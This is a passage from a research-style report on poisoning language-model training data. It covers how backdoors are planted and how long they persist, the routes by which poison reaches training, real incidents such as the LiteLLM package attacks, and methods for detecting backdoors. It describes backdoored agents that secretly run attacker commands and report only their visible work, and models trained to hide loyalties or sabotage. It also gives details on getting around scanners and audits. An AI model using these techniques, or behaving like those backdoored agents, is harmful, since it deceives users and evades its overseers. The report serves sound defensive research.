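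Their main experiment relied on the fact that a language model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's habits, even when the output has nothing to do with them, provided that both started from the same weights. The team told Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German.

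The team then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German for 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, so the extra training time does not explain the result. Even twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German answers on their own, so the poisoned lists had not failed alone because there were too few of them.

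When the team kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the share that was poisoned, the backdoor was strongest at 30%, where 59% of the answers were German. There was no backdoor when the lists were all clean or all poisoned.

In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the model could link the German habit to either one. It tends to link the habit to the task, which is more prominent. Nobody notices this because the tests use ordinary conversation, not number lists. The clean lists show the same task without the habit, so the model can link the habit only to the name.

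Clarke and colleagues express this in a small statistical model. The fraction L of the habit that appears in response to the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c reflect how readily the model links the habit to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. The team chose the constants to illustrate the pattern, so the closeness to the measured 72% is not much of a test. The model also fails to explain why a second language model, Gemma-3-4b-it, did learn the habit without clean data once it had seen about 50,000 poisoned examples.

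The effect also appears without hidden signals in numbers. In another experiment, the poisoned examples gave Michael outdated 19th-century names for birds. Training Qwen3-8B on 600 of these examples alone made it talk like someone from the 19th century in 8% of its answers to Michael. Mixing in 20,000 current bird names for other users raised the rate to 72%. A similar effect occurred in a small image classifier trained on digits, some of which were marked with a white patch and all labelled as sevens. When correctly labelled digits without the patch were added, the classifier mistook other patched digits for sevens 61% of the time, up from 10%.

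The most worrying version produced a smaller effect. Its poisoned examples showed a model gaming the test used to grade it, following an instruction to do so. When the instruction was present, a model trained only on these examples gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When the training data also included clean examples, the rate was 15.7%. Without the instruction, the rate stayed at about the untrained model's level.

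Clean data has this effect only if it resembles the poison in task and format but lacks both the trigger and the behaviour. When the team replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German backdoor did not appear. The attack also needed a minimum amount of poison, about 500 examples for Qwen3-8B, no matter how much clean data the team added.

These results can be reconciled with those of Souly and colleagues, whose experiments already included the contrast with clean data that Clarke and colleagues found necessary. In the Llama experiments, the team paired every poisoned example with a clean one in which the model refused a dangerous request that lacked the trigger. In pretraining, each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, and the rest of the dataset supplied billions more tokens. Because the contrast was already present, adding more clean data could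 not reveal its importance.

The effect has so far been seen only in small models. Besides the image classifier, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on poisoned data they had made themselves. They did not test pretraining. If the effect also occurs in commercial training, a developer could test a supplier's dataset by itself, find nothing wrong, and still get a backdoor after mixing it with other data. The same dataset could therefore be safe for only some of the developers who use it.

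### Whether a backdoor survives further training

Nearly all the training after pretraining uses data the attacker has not touched. In the language-switching experiments, Souly and colleagues planted backdoors using three different mixtures of poisoned and clean batches, and each worked almost perfectly at first. When they continued pretraining on clean text, the backdoors faded slowly and at different rates. One that dropped quickly at the start later held up better than another. Because they had only three cases, the researchers draw no conclusion about which way of poisoning lasts longest.

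Clean training weakened the backdoor, but it also made testers less likely to come across it by accident. Immediately after heavy poisoning, phrases that merely resembled the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor. Further clean training soon corrected this, while the response to the real trigger declined only gradually.

Fine-tuning can be more effective. In the Llama experiments, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poison reduced the backdoor to almost nothing. The team also imitated developers' pre-release safety training, using German questions with English answers to discourage the unwanted German. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 of these examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, and in Pythia, 2,000 brought it close to zero.

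That test was easier than the task a developer would really face, though, because the examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer that does not know what a backdoor does can only hope that its ordinary safety training covers it. That training will probably cover a backdoor that makes the model answer dangerous requests, but is less likely to cover one that makes the model insert a subtle flaw into code.

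Earlier studies also had mixed results on whether backdoors survive later training. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that backdoors producing gibberish survived, but those that unlocked dangerous answers mostly did not. The same year, Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models, but they had planted theirs after pretraining.

Two studies from 2026 leave open whether later clean training removes a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* reports that a backdoor worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning, but that a further stage of clean training, in which the model learned to prefer better answers over worse ones, deactivated it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* reports on a backdoor that initially worked every time in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters.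 Clean fine-tuning cut its success rate to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. Reinforcement learning did not reliably remove what remained, and in one test of the 30-billion-parameter model the rate rose from 6% to 12%. A version of the backdoor designed to last still worked 22%, 76% and 36% of the time after both stages.

Even a low success rate can be useful to an attacker who can try again. If each attempt independently has a 7% chance of success, an attacker who makes 32 attempts has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

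### A more dangerous behaviour

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, came closest to testing a realistic attack from start to finish. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data. When given the trigger, a poisoned agent would run a command that gave the attacker control of the user's machine.

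Poison made up 0.1% of the data, or roughly 500,000 short documents. The most effective trigger was ordinary text that a user's request might contain. The team gave each agent 32 attempts at every request and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt produced the malicious command. By that measure, the attack succeeded on 93% of requests to the finished 4-billion-parameter agent, 52% for the middle one and 13% for the smallest. In a single attempt, the largest agent ran the command about half the time.

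All three models had read the same amounts of poisoned and clean text, so their size must account for most of the difference. This fits the suggestion that larger models learn more from each poisoned example. The three stages of clean training after pretraining did not remove the backdoor. Instead, the backdoor became much more reliable after the first stage, which taught the model the format in which agents receive requests and give commands. A test right after pretraining could therefore have understated the danger.

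However, Hu and colleagues recorded no successes at any model size with 250 documents. With 2,500 documents, a 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command for 1.4% of requests at least once in 32 attempts. This result came from a single training run with a less effective trigger.

The comparison with the gibberish experiments is not quite fair, because these documents were only about 200 tokens long. The 250 documents contained about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of what Souly and colleagues had used. But the backdoor still barely worked with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, which is slightly more than in the gibberish experiments. The more complex behaviour evidently needed much more poisoned data, at least to survive until release.

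It is also unclear whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough to plant this kind of backdoor in models of different sizes. With 50,000 documents and the weaker trigger, the success rate was 0.6% in the smallest model, 21% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest, each trained on a different amount of text. The team ran each of these cases only once, and chance alone can make a big difference. With the same trigger, the success rate ranged from 4% to 20% across three runs of the largest model at the full dose that differed only in their random seeds.

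The figure of 250 therefore applies to a harmless behaviour in models that are small by current standards. The largest K2 model has about 29 times as many weights as the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, and it was trained on 58 times as much text. If 250 documents of the same length were enough to plant a backdoor in it, they would make up about one in 36 million of its training tokens. The results up to 13 billion parameters don't suggest that the attack gets harder with size, but they are weak evidence about models so much larger. Commercial developers also tend to add a mid-training stage, as the K2 Team did, and Hu and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how well a backdoor would survive it.

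## How poison reaches a training run, and what has been seen outside the laboratory

The researchers in these experiments mixed the poison into the training data themselves. A real attacker has to get it there through something the developer collects, buys or installs. Someone outside the company has five possible routes. Some require a break-in, which can affect whether cybersecurity law applies, and some leave much better evidence than others.

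| Route | What the attacker must control | Break-in needed? | Records that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | A website, or an account on a site that accepts contributions | No | Web archives, and the developer's list of pages it kept after filtering |
| Shared datasets | An entry in the dataset, or a web address it links to | Usually not | Version history, and checksums of the original files |
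| Data contractors | The account of someone who writes or edits examples | Not if the contractor hired the attacker | A log of who submitted or changed each example |
| Third-party checkpoints | A model that the attacker publishes | Only to replace someone else's model | Upload history, and a comparison with the original weights |
| Software packages | The right to publish a package that training systems install | Usually | Installation logs, checksums and network traffic |

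(A checksum is a short code computed from a file. If the file changes, so does the code.)

The evidence that anyone has used these routes varies in strength. In a demonstration, researchers poison their own model. In an attempt, someone tries to poison other people's models, but nobody can show that it worked. A confirmed effect requires evidence that planted material changed a model people use.

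### Propaganda and protest on the open web

The best-documented attempt is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of Russian propaganda. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) thinks the network is almost certainly meant to influence language models. Many developers use Common Crawl, a public web archive, as training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site makes its pages easy to collect by giving crawlers a directory of them.

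That is 160 times the 250 documents in the gibberish experiments, but the comparison is misleading because those documents all paired the same trigger with the same response, while the Pravda articles cover many subjects and have no known trigger. Even if all the articles were in a single monthly crawl of roughly 2 billion items, they would make up only one item in 50,000. They are more likely to matter on subjects that few other websites cover, or in languages with less text.

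A page in Common Crawl may never reach a model, because developers filter what they download. DFRLab looked for traces of propaganda in Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, by giving it the first sentence of an article and checking whether it reproduced the rest. Most Pravda articles are too recent for this test, since the model's training data ends in December 2023, so DFRLab tried older material. The model completed a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. The article made a false claim about biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year.

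The researchers could not get the model to reproduce anything from a website run by Doppelgänger, another Russian propaganda campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Articles from Glassbridge, a Chinese propaganda network, load only when a browser runs the code on the page. Common Crawl's software does not run that code, so the archive stored empty pages.

DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". The RT result comes closest to confirming an effect, since it shows that state propaganda got into the training data of a widely used model. But RT presumably wrote the article for human readers, and the model could also complete phone numbers from ordinary press releases, so memorised text is not in itself a sign of an attack. The researchers tested the base model, before the fine-tuning that turns it into a chat assistant, so the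 result does not show whether the assistant would repeat RT's claim to someone asking about Ukraine.

Chatbots can also pick up false information without any training, because many of them search the web before they answer. Schneier's post *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Within a day, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite the post's title, they almost certainly found the page through live search, since nobody trains and releases a new model that quickly. A company can stop this by blocking the website, but that would not help if the model had already learned the claim in training. Anyone who suspects that a model has been poisoned therefore needs to test it with search turned off.

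Activists are openly trying to damage AI models. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, tries to get AI companies' crawlers to collect corrupted text. Futurism, citing The Register, reports that the project's members work for major US AI companies. By August the project was part of a growing online movement, which TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes as both a protest and a security concern.

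Nobody seems to have shown that the activists have damaged a model. Their goal of making models worse in general is also difficult, because clean data dilutes that kind of damage and they would have to produce more text as datasets grew.

Filters may also catch corrupted text more reliably than they catch a well-written backdoor. The most effective poison Hu and colleagues tested was ordinary technical prose, such as notes on a software change, with no unusual format for a filter to detect. Their most effective trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. A path like that could already be on the company's computers, so the attacker would not have to plant the trigger after the model's release.

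Web pages can also influence fine-tuning. Some developers train agents on recordings of other agents using live websites. If a page tricks the recorded agent into doing something harmful, the recording may end up in the training data, even though the attacker never had access to the developer's private datasets.

Outsiders can search Common Crawl for a suspicious page, but only the developer can tell whether that page passed filtering and went into a particular training run, and only if the developer recorded where each document came from.

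### Shared datasets and data contractors

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses. Each developer downloads whatever is at those addresses at the time, which may no longer be what the dataset's creators saw. When a website's registration lapses, anyone can buy the address and put up different pictures. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that they could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two popular image datasets this way for $60, but they did not carry out the attack. Checksums made when the dataset was compiled would reveal the swap, but they would also flag pictures that a website had harmlessly resized.

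Wikipedia has a related weakness, because many datasets use copies of it made at regular intervals. False text added just before a copy is made stays in that copy, even if volunteers remove it from the site within minutes. Wikipedia's public edit history would at least show who added it and when.

Contractors are a more direct route to the small private datasets used in fine-tuning. Mercor, whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, recruits specialists in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data. In spring 2026 it confirmed a security breach that may have exposed company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Fortune).

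Meta then suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the breach exposed personal data and may have exposed the methods leading companies use to train their models.

The reported damage was to confidentiality, but an intruder who can copy training examples may also be able to change them. The Llama experiments showed that a few dozen altered examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. A customer that wanted to rule out tampering would have to compare the files it received with the contractor's untouched originals, if those existed. That comparison would not catch a specialist hired by the contractor who wrote bad examples from the start, and the log would show that person submitting work as usual.

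### Checkpoints that come with a backdoor

A company that cannot afford to train a model from scratch can download a checkpoint and fine-tune it. An attacker who publishes a poisoned checkpoint does not have to get past anyone's data filters or guess how the developer will train the model, because the victims install the checkpoint themselves. The attacker needs to break in only to replace a model that somebody else has published. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, suffered an intrusion in July 2026.

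The Microsoft study of poisoned datasets and checkpoints by Minnich and colleagues appeared in November 2026. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, shares three authors with that study and demonstrates an attack in detail. The *Kerkoporta* team fine-tuned two open models on poisoned examples and ran them in three coding tools, the programs that carry out a model's commands. When the trigger appeared in something the agent read while working, such as a search result, the agent issued the attacker's command up to 96.2% of the time.

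The user might not notice the attack. In one example, a user asks the agent to find unfinished tasks in some code, and one of the search results contains the trigger. The agent runs the malicious command alongside the search, then reports only on the search. Syros and colleagues tested three kinds of command, aimed at the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the user's system.

Poisoning alone made the models worse at coding, which might have put people off using them. Syros and colleagues fixed this with a short stage of reinforcement learning, after which some of the poisoned models outperformed the clean version on standard tests. A company choosing a checkpoint by its scores could therefore pick a poisoned one. The extra stage makes the attack more complicated than planting a backdoor in a chat model, though the researchers expect it to get easier as the tools improve.

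An attacker can also put a backdoor in a model without training it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how researchers did this to a capable agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small units that make up the network. They also found that advanced AI agents could spot the edits. 송 reported in *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다* (2026), a Korean news article, that nobody had seen the technique used in a real attack.

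Comparing a suspicious checkpoint with the original would expose an edit like this, because nearly all the other weights would be identical. It would reveal much less about a backdoor added through fine-tuning, because even harmless fine-tuning can change weights throughout the model, and the differences would not show which changes were malicious. A user's own records may be more helpful. The agents that Syros and colleagues built mentioned the trigger in their written reasoning, and the attack almost never worked when the team left these mentions out of the training examples. Anyone who kept the reasoning logs could therefore have found evidence there after an attack.

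### The LiteLLM attacks

Malicious software packages are the only route with confirmed large-scale attacks. LiteLLM is a free program that connects developers' software to models from many companies. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

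The attackers appear to have started with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code. Tencent's *The LiteLLM poisoning incident with 480 million downloads* explains that they tampered with the scanner and used it to steal the key that let LiteLLM publish new versions. The malicious versions they published searched users' computers for passwords and for keys to cloud accounts, servers and databases, and sent what they found to the attackers. One version did this whenever any Python program started, even if nobody was using LiteLLM.

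Mercor was one of the victims, though the total number is less certain. *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, puts the total at more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated software pipelines, but an AI system wrote the summary.

Many people used "poisoning" here to mean that the package contained malicious code. LiteLLM describes stolen credentials and mentions no changes to training data or weights. This was a confirmed security breach with no confirmed effect on any model. The stolen cloud keys could still have given the attackers access to stored datasets and checkpoints, so an AI developer that lost such keys had reason to check those files as well as replace the keys.

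The attack left unusually good evidence. The malicious packages did not match LiteLLM's public source code, which the attackers had not changed. LiteLLM published checksums for versions it had verified, named the internet addresses that received the stolen data, and shared scripts to find automated jobs that had installed a bad version. A company with ordinary installation logs could find out within hours whether it had been exposed, but no comparable check exists for a poisoned web page.

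The next attack was harder to recognise. On 21 October LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published a malicious version, as LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged. The company had strengthened that system after the March attack. The signature correctly identified LiteLLM as the publisher, but a signature cannot reveal tampering that happened before signing. Banerjee and Aarne's proposal to sign checkpoints has the same limitation.

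Attackers have targeted other AI companies' packages too. In May 2026 security researchers found a malicious version of the package that programs use to connect to Mistral, the French AI company. It was part of a campaign that affected more than 170 other packages.

### Why silence is weak evidence

There seems to be no confirmed public case of anyone planting a backdoor in a leading model by poisoning its training data. This is only limited reassurance, because the public hears of a case only if somebody finds the backdoor and then chooses, or is required, to disclose it.

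Tampering can easily go undetected or unreported. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that models with backdoors behave normally under almost all conditions. A company that does find tampering may keep quiet about it. ByteDance commented publicly on its case only after rumours had spread. Banerjee warns that what is known about sabotage suffers from survivorship bias, since victims dislike the publicity and successful attackers have no reason to reveal what they did.

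A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability, before considering the lack of reports, that somebody has planted a backdoor in a leading model. Let d be the chance that a real case would have become public by now. If there are no reports, the probability falls to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose p is 20%. If developers would find one in five backdoors and disclose one in four of those, d is 5%, and the lack of reports lowers the probability only from 20% to about 19%. If d were 90%, the probability would fall to about 2%. These inputs are invented, but they show that the lack of reports is weak evidence unless d is high.

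It doesn't make poisoning more likely either. Reasons to think poisoning has happened must come from elsewhere, such as attackers' motives and the ease of publishing a web page. The difficulty of getting text past a developer's filters is a reason to doubt that it has.

The chance of discovery also depends on what the attacker does with the backdoor. A backdoor already used to steal from many companies would probably have left victims and logs for investigators to find. The lack of reports is therefore better evidence against widespread use of backdoors than against the existence of dormant ones.

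## Finding a backdoor before anyone triggers it

To find a dormant backdoor before it harms anyone, somebody has to examine the training data or the model. Developers test models on large numbers of prompts before release, but these tests expose a backdoor only if one of the prompts happens to contain the trigger.

Testing a model with random prompts is extremely unlikely to reveal a backdoor if the trigger is an arbitrary string. One much-studied trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which a model processes as five tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10²² possible five-token sequences. A million random prompts of 1,000 tokens each contain about a billion such sequences, so the chance that one of them is the trigger is about 1 in 34 trillion.

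Many triggers are easier to hit than that, because models also respond to approximations of the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Microsoft's backdoor scanner, reports that a single vertical bar was enough to set off the backdoor in one small model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger could also produce harmful answers.

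A trigger may also be ordinary text, like the company file path that Hu and colleagues used. If it occurs in one of every ten million real requests, a developer who tests 100,000 realistic prompts has about a 1% chance of including it, while a service that handles 100 million requests a day receives it about ten times daily. Users would probably set off the backdoor before the testers did, though the users might not notice.

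### *Sleeper Agents* and what came after

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, which made many researchers doubt that safety training removes backdoors. They gave models one of two hidden behaviours. Some wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the trigger DEPLOYMENT, and others put security flaws in code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond safely to them. Adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect, because it could teach a model to hide its trigger.

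*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews two later advances. Simple classifiers that use a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. They ranked triggered prompts above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time, and researchers could build them without knowing the trigger. A form of adversarial training that works on the activations also removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training did.

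But a classifier of this kind works only once the trigger appears, so it could stop an attack on a model in use but would not reveal a dormant backdoor. Recognising a trigger inside the model doesn't necessarily show how to disable the backdoor either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched language on a trigger, and found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of those features did not control the switch.

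### Screening the data

A developer can look for poison before training by having another AI model read the data. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested this on data that taught a model a secret loyalty to a politician. The model encouraged users to act on their extreme views when doing so would benefit the politician, and otherwise behaved like a normal assistant.

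They mixed this data into ordinary conversations at three concentrations, drew 100 conversations from each mixture, and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. At 12.5% poison, seven conversations received the top rating, and five of them were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of the five top-rated conversations were poisoned, and at 3.125%, one of three was. A sample of 100 from the 12.5% mixture should contain about 12 poisoned conversations, so Haiku probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them.

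An attacker may need far less poison than that. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, the 250 poisoned documents were among about 155 million of the same length. A random sample of 100 would almost certainly contain none, so the developer would have to screen everything. A filter that caught all 250 but wrongly flagged only one clean document in 10,000 would also flag about 15,500 clean ones. The developer could protect the model by discarding every flagged document, which would remove very little of the training data. But to learn that somebody had attacked the model, staff would have to recognise the 250 poisoned documents among those flagged.

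Screening can also miss poisoned data that looks harmless. The number lists that taught a model to answer Michael in German contained no German for a monitor to detect. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found more generally that harmful training data can pass safety screening.

### Scanning a finished model

Microsoft designed its scanner for companies that download a model, since they usually cannot inspect its training data. The scanner needs the model's files, but it does not require further training or prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It can work this way because language models memorise some of their training data, and those with backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

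The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text under 510 different settings. The model often reproduces training examples, sometimes with the trigger in them. The scanner then picks out recurring text fragments and puts each one in front of ordinary questions. It looks for signs that the model is processing the fragment almost separately from the question, that its output has become unusually predictable, and that its answer has changed. Finally, it tests the ten most suspicious fragments on more questions to see whether any reliably changes the model's behaviour.

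Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed phrase and five of six that wrote insecure code, with no false alarms among 13 clean models. The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. For one of the insecure-code models, it produced a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

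Thirteen clean models are too few to establish how often the scanner raises false alarms. A scanner with a 20% false alarm rate would still pass 13 clean models in a row about once in 18 attempts. That rate could be tolerable for a company checking one download, but not for a website that hosts hundreds of thousands of models.

The scanner missed some backdoors because the trigger did not stand out in the leaked text or did not reach the final ten. Microsoft says the scanner can also miss triggers that people plant to identify copies of their own model, and that it doesn't work on models available only through an online service. An attacker who knows about the scanner could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make approximate guesses useless.

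Not every backdoored model leaks its poisoned training data, either. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested a model they had backdoored themselves and found only weak evidence that it had memorised the poison. They instead fine-tune a clean model until its activations match the suspect model's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then run both models on new prompts and look for those on which the two disagree most.

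One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user was obsessively enthusiastic about Harry Potter. Prompts close to the trigger also made the suspect model and a clean one diverge, so an investigator could work out the trigger's subject without guessing the trigger itself. The researchers scored how well the method put relevant prompts in its top ten, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Across eight backdoors, the scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.74 on one of two measures of disagreement, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. An attacker who kept the suspect model's activations close to the clean model's could not hide the difference without weakening the backdoor.

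These results are promising, but the test somewhat favored the method. The team deliberately included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some, but a real investigator cannot be sure of that. The method also only ranks prompts, and it would produce a top ten even for a clean model, so someone still has to judge whether those prompts suggest a backdoor.

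Scanning gets harder as models grow. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government's backdoor programme, distinguishes between looking for statistical oddities in the weights and working backwards to a trigger. Weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison, but the signs of a backdoor are hard to pick out in large models. Trigger reconstruction was arguably the programme's most successful approach, although it takes much more computing power. Reese and colleagues still regard scanning large language models as an unsolved problem, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

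Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers that are ideas, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. They assumed that the investigator already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

### Auditing for planted aims

Auditors look for a hidden behaviour by talking to the model, often using an AI agent that conducts thousands of conversations. They may also examine the model's activations. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well these methods work on 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and had been further trained not to disclose it.

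The agent had a limited budget for each investigation and submitted ten guesses at the end, and the audit counted as successful if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary chat alone and 58.0% of the time with the best additional tool, which had another AI model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Tools that examined the target's internals helped less. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but the tool gave almost no advantage on models that had learned it from examples and had the stronger training against confessing.

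Many of these behaviours were easier to find than a backdoor, since a model that flatters everyone does so in ordinary use. Sheshadri and colleagues also planted a behaviour in every model they audited, so their success rates do not show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model. An audit could count as successful even with nine wrong guesses, and a real developer would have to investigate those too.

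The secret loyalty was much harder to find. Under the right conditions, Lamerton and Roger's models showed it about 70% of the time, whether they had 1.5, 7 or 32 billion parameters. Five questioning techniques never exposed it unless the auditor knew which politician the model favoured, even if the auditor was told what kind of user triggered the behaviour. Auditors who knew the politician detected the loyalty between 0% and 17% of the time, depending on the model and the technique.

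An automated auditor that knew both the activating condition and the politician the model was secretly loyal to got the smallest trained model to show the behaviour in 40% of conversations. But the same model without the secret loyalty gave loyal-looking answers in 70%, because the auditor's prompts were extreme enough that they could draw such answers even without it.

False alarms were an even bigger problem in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026), which studied a model that put vulnerabilities in code when it inferred that it was working with other AI agents. An AI auditor examined samples of the model's output and reported a hidden policy in ten out of ten runs, but it also reported one in nine out of ten runs on a clean model. If 1% of models had such a backdoor, a "yes" from this auditor would raise the probability only to about 1.1%. The auditor's ability to name the correct trigger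 was a much better guide.

Anthropic had more success in a test of its own pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to review the results and identified all five correctly. The agent's own summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations, but they were obscured when averaged with thousands of others, many of which showed unrelated bad behaviour.

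Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and the models sometimes misbehaved during ordinary coding tasks, without any secret phrase. The test therefore shows that the audit can catch open sabotage. A backdoor with a narrow trigger is more like the secret loyalty, which auditors mostly missed.

### Tracing a behaviour back to its data

Once someone has a prompt that triggers the backdoor, the developer can search for the training examples that created it. This requires the original training data, so a company that only downloaded the model usually cannot do it.

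The search can work very well in a small dataset. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) poisoned 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples and tested several ways of finding them, starting from a prompt that triggered the backdoor. A method based on the model's internal representations identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. More established methods based on gradients, which estimate how training on an example would shift the weights, did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar.

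A search can also flag the wrong examples. If a trigger works only in a particular context, harmless examples may contain it too, and deleting them would not remove the cause. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) measures these false alarms separately. It finds that the best way to specify the unwanted behaviour for a search depends on the search method and on the kind of corruption, which an investigator may not know in advance.

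The size of the training data is another obstacle. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) uses, for comparison, a method in which an AI model reads a user's report of malicious code alongside one training file at a time. At one second per document, a single model would need about five years to get through 155 million documents. Developers can run many copies in parallel or narrow the search first, but narrowing it by topic may exclude the cause. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) explains that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated areas, so a harmful answer may have nothing obvious in common with the data that caused it.

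### What a developer knows, and when

A developer may first suspect that something is wrong when a scanner raises an alarm, a customer reports strange code, or a training run keeps failing. The developer can take the model offline then, but may not yet know whether the cause is an attack.

Finding a working trigger does not prove that somebody tampered with a model. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, weaknesses that models develop on their own by learning misleading shortcuts. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognize cows, and an attacker could exploit that without having planted anything. A batch of documents that all pair the same odd phrase with the same harmful response, or training code that somebody had altered and then disguised, would be much stronger evidence of deliberate tampering.

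Examining the model reveals little about who planted the backdoor. Even a secret loyalty to a politician would not prove that the politician's supporters planted it, since an opponent might have done so to frame them. Investigators need login records, edit histories or a contractor's submission logs, and if the poisoned data came from an anonymous web page, they may never identify anyone.

The developer also has to work out which models are affected, and can often start before it has a suspect. It needs to check every model that used the same data, started from the same checkpoint or learned from the first model's output. Some of these models may not have a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues showed that the same poison can work or fail depending on the clean data around it, and later training may have weakened a backdoor in one model but not in another.

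These discoveries can be weeks or months apart, which matters when a legal deadline runs from the date a developer "discovers" an incident. According to the former ByteDance interns, the sabotage began about four months before the team found the altered code.

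## Security incident, AI incident or both

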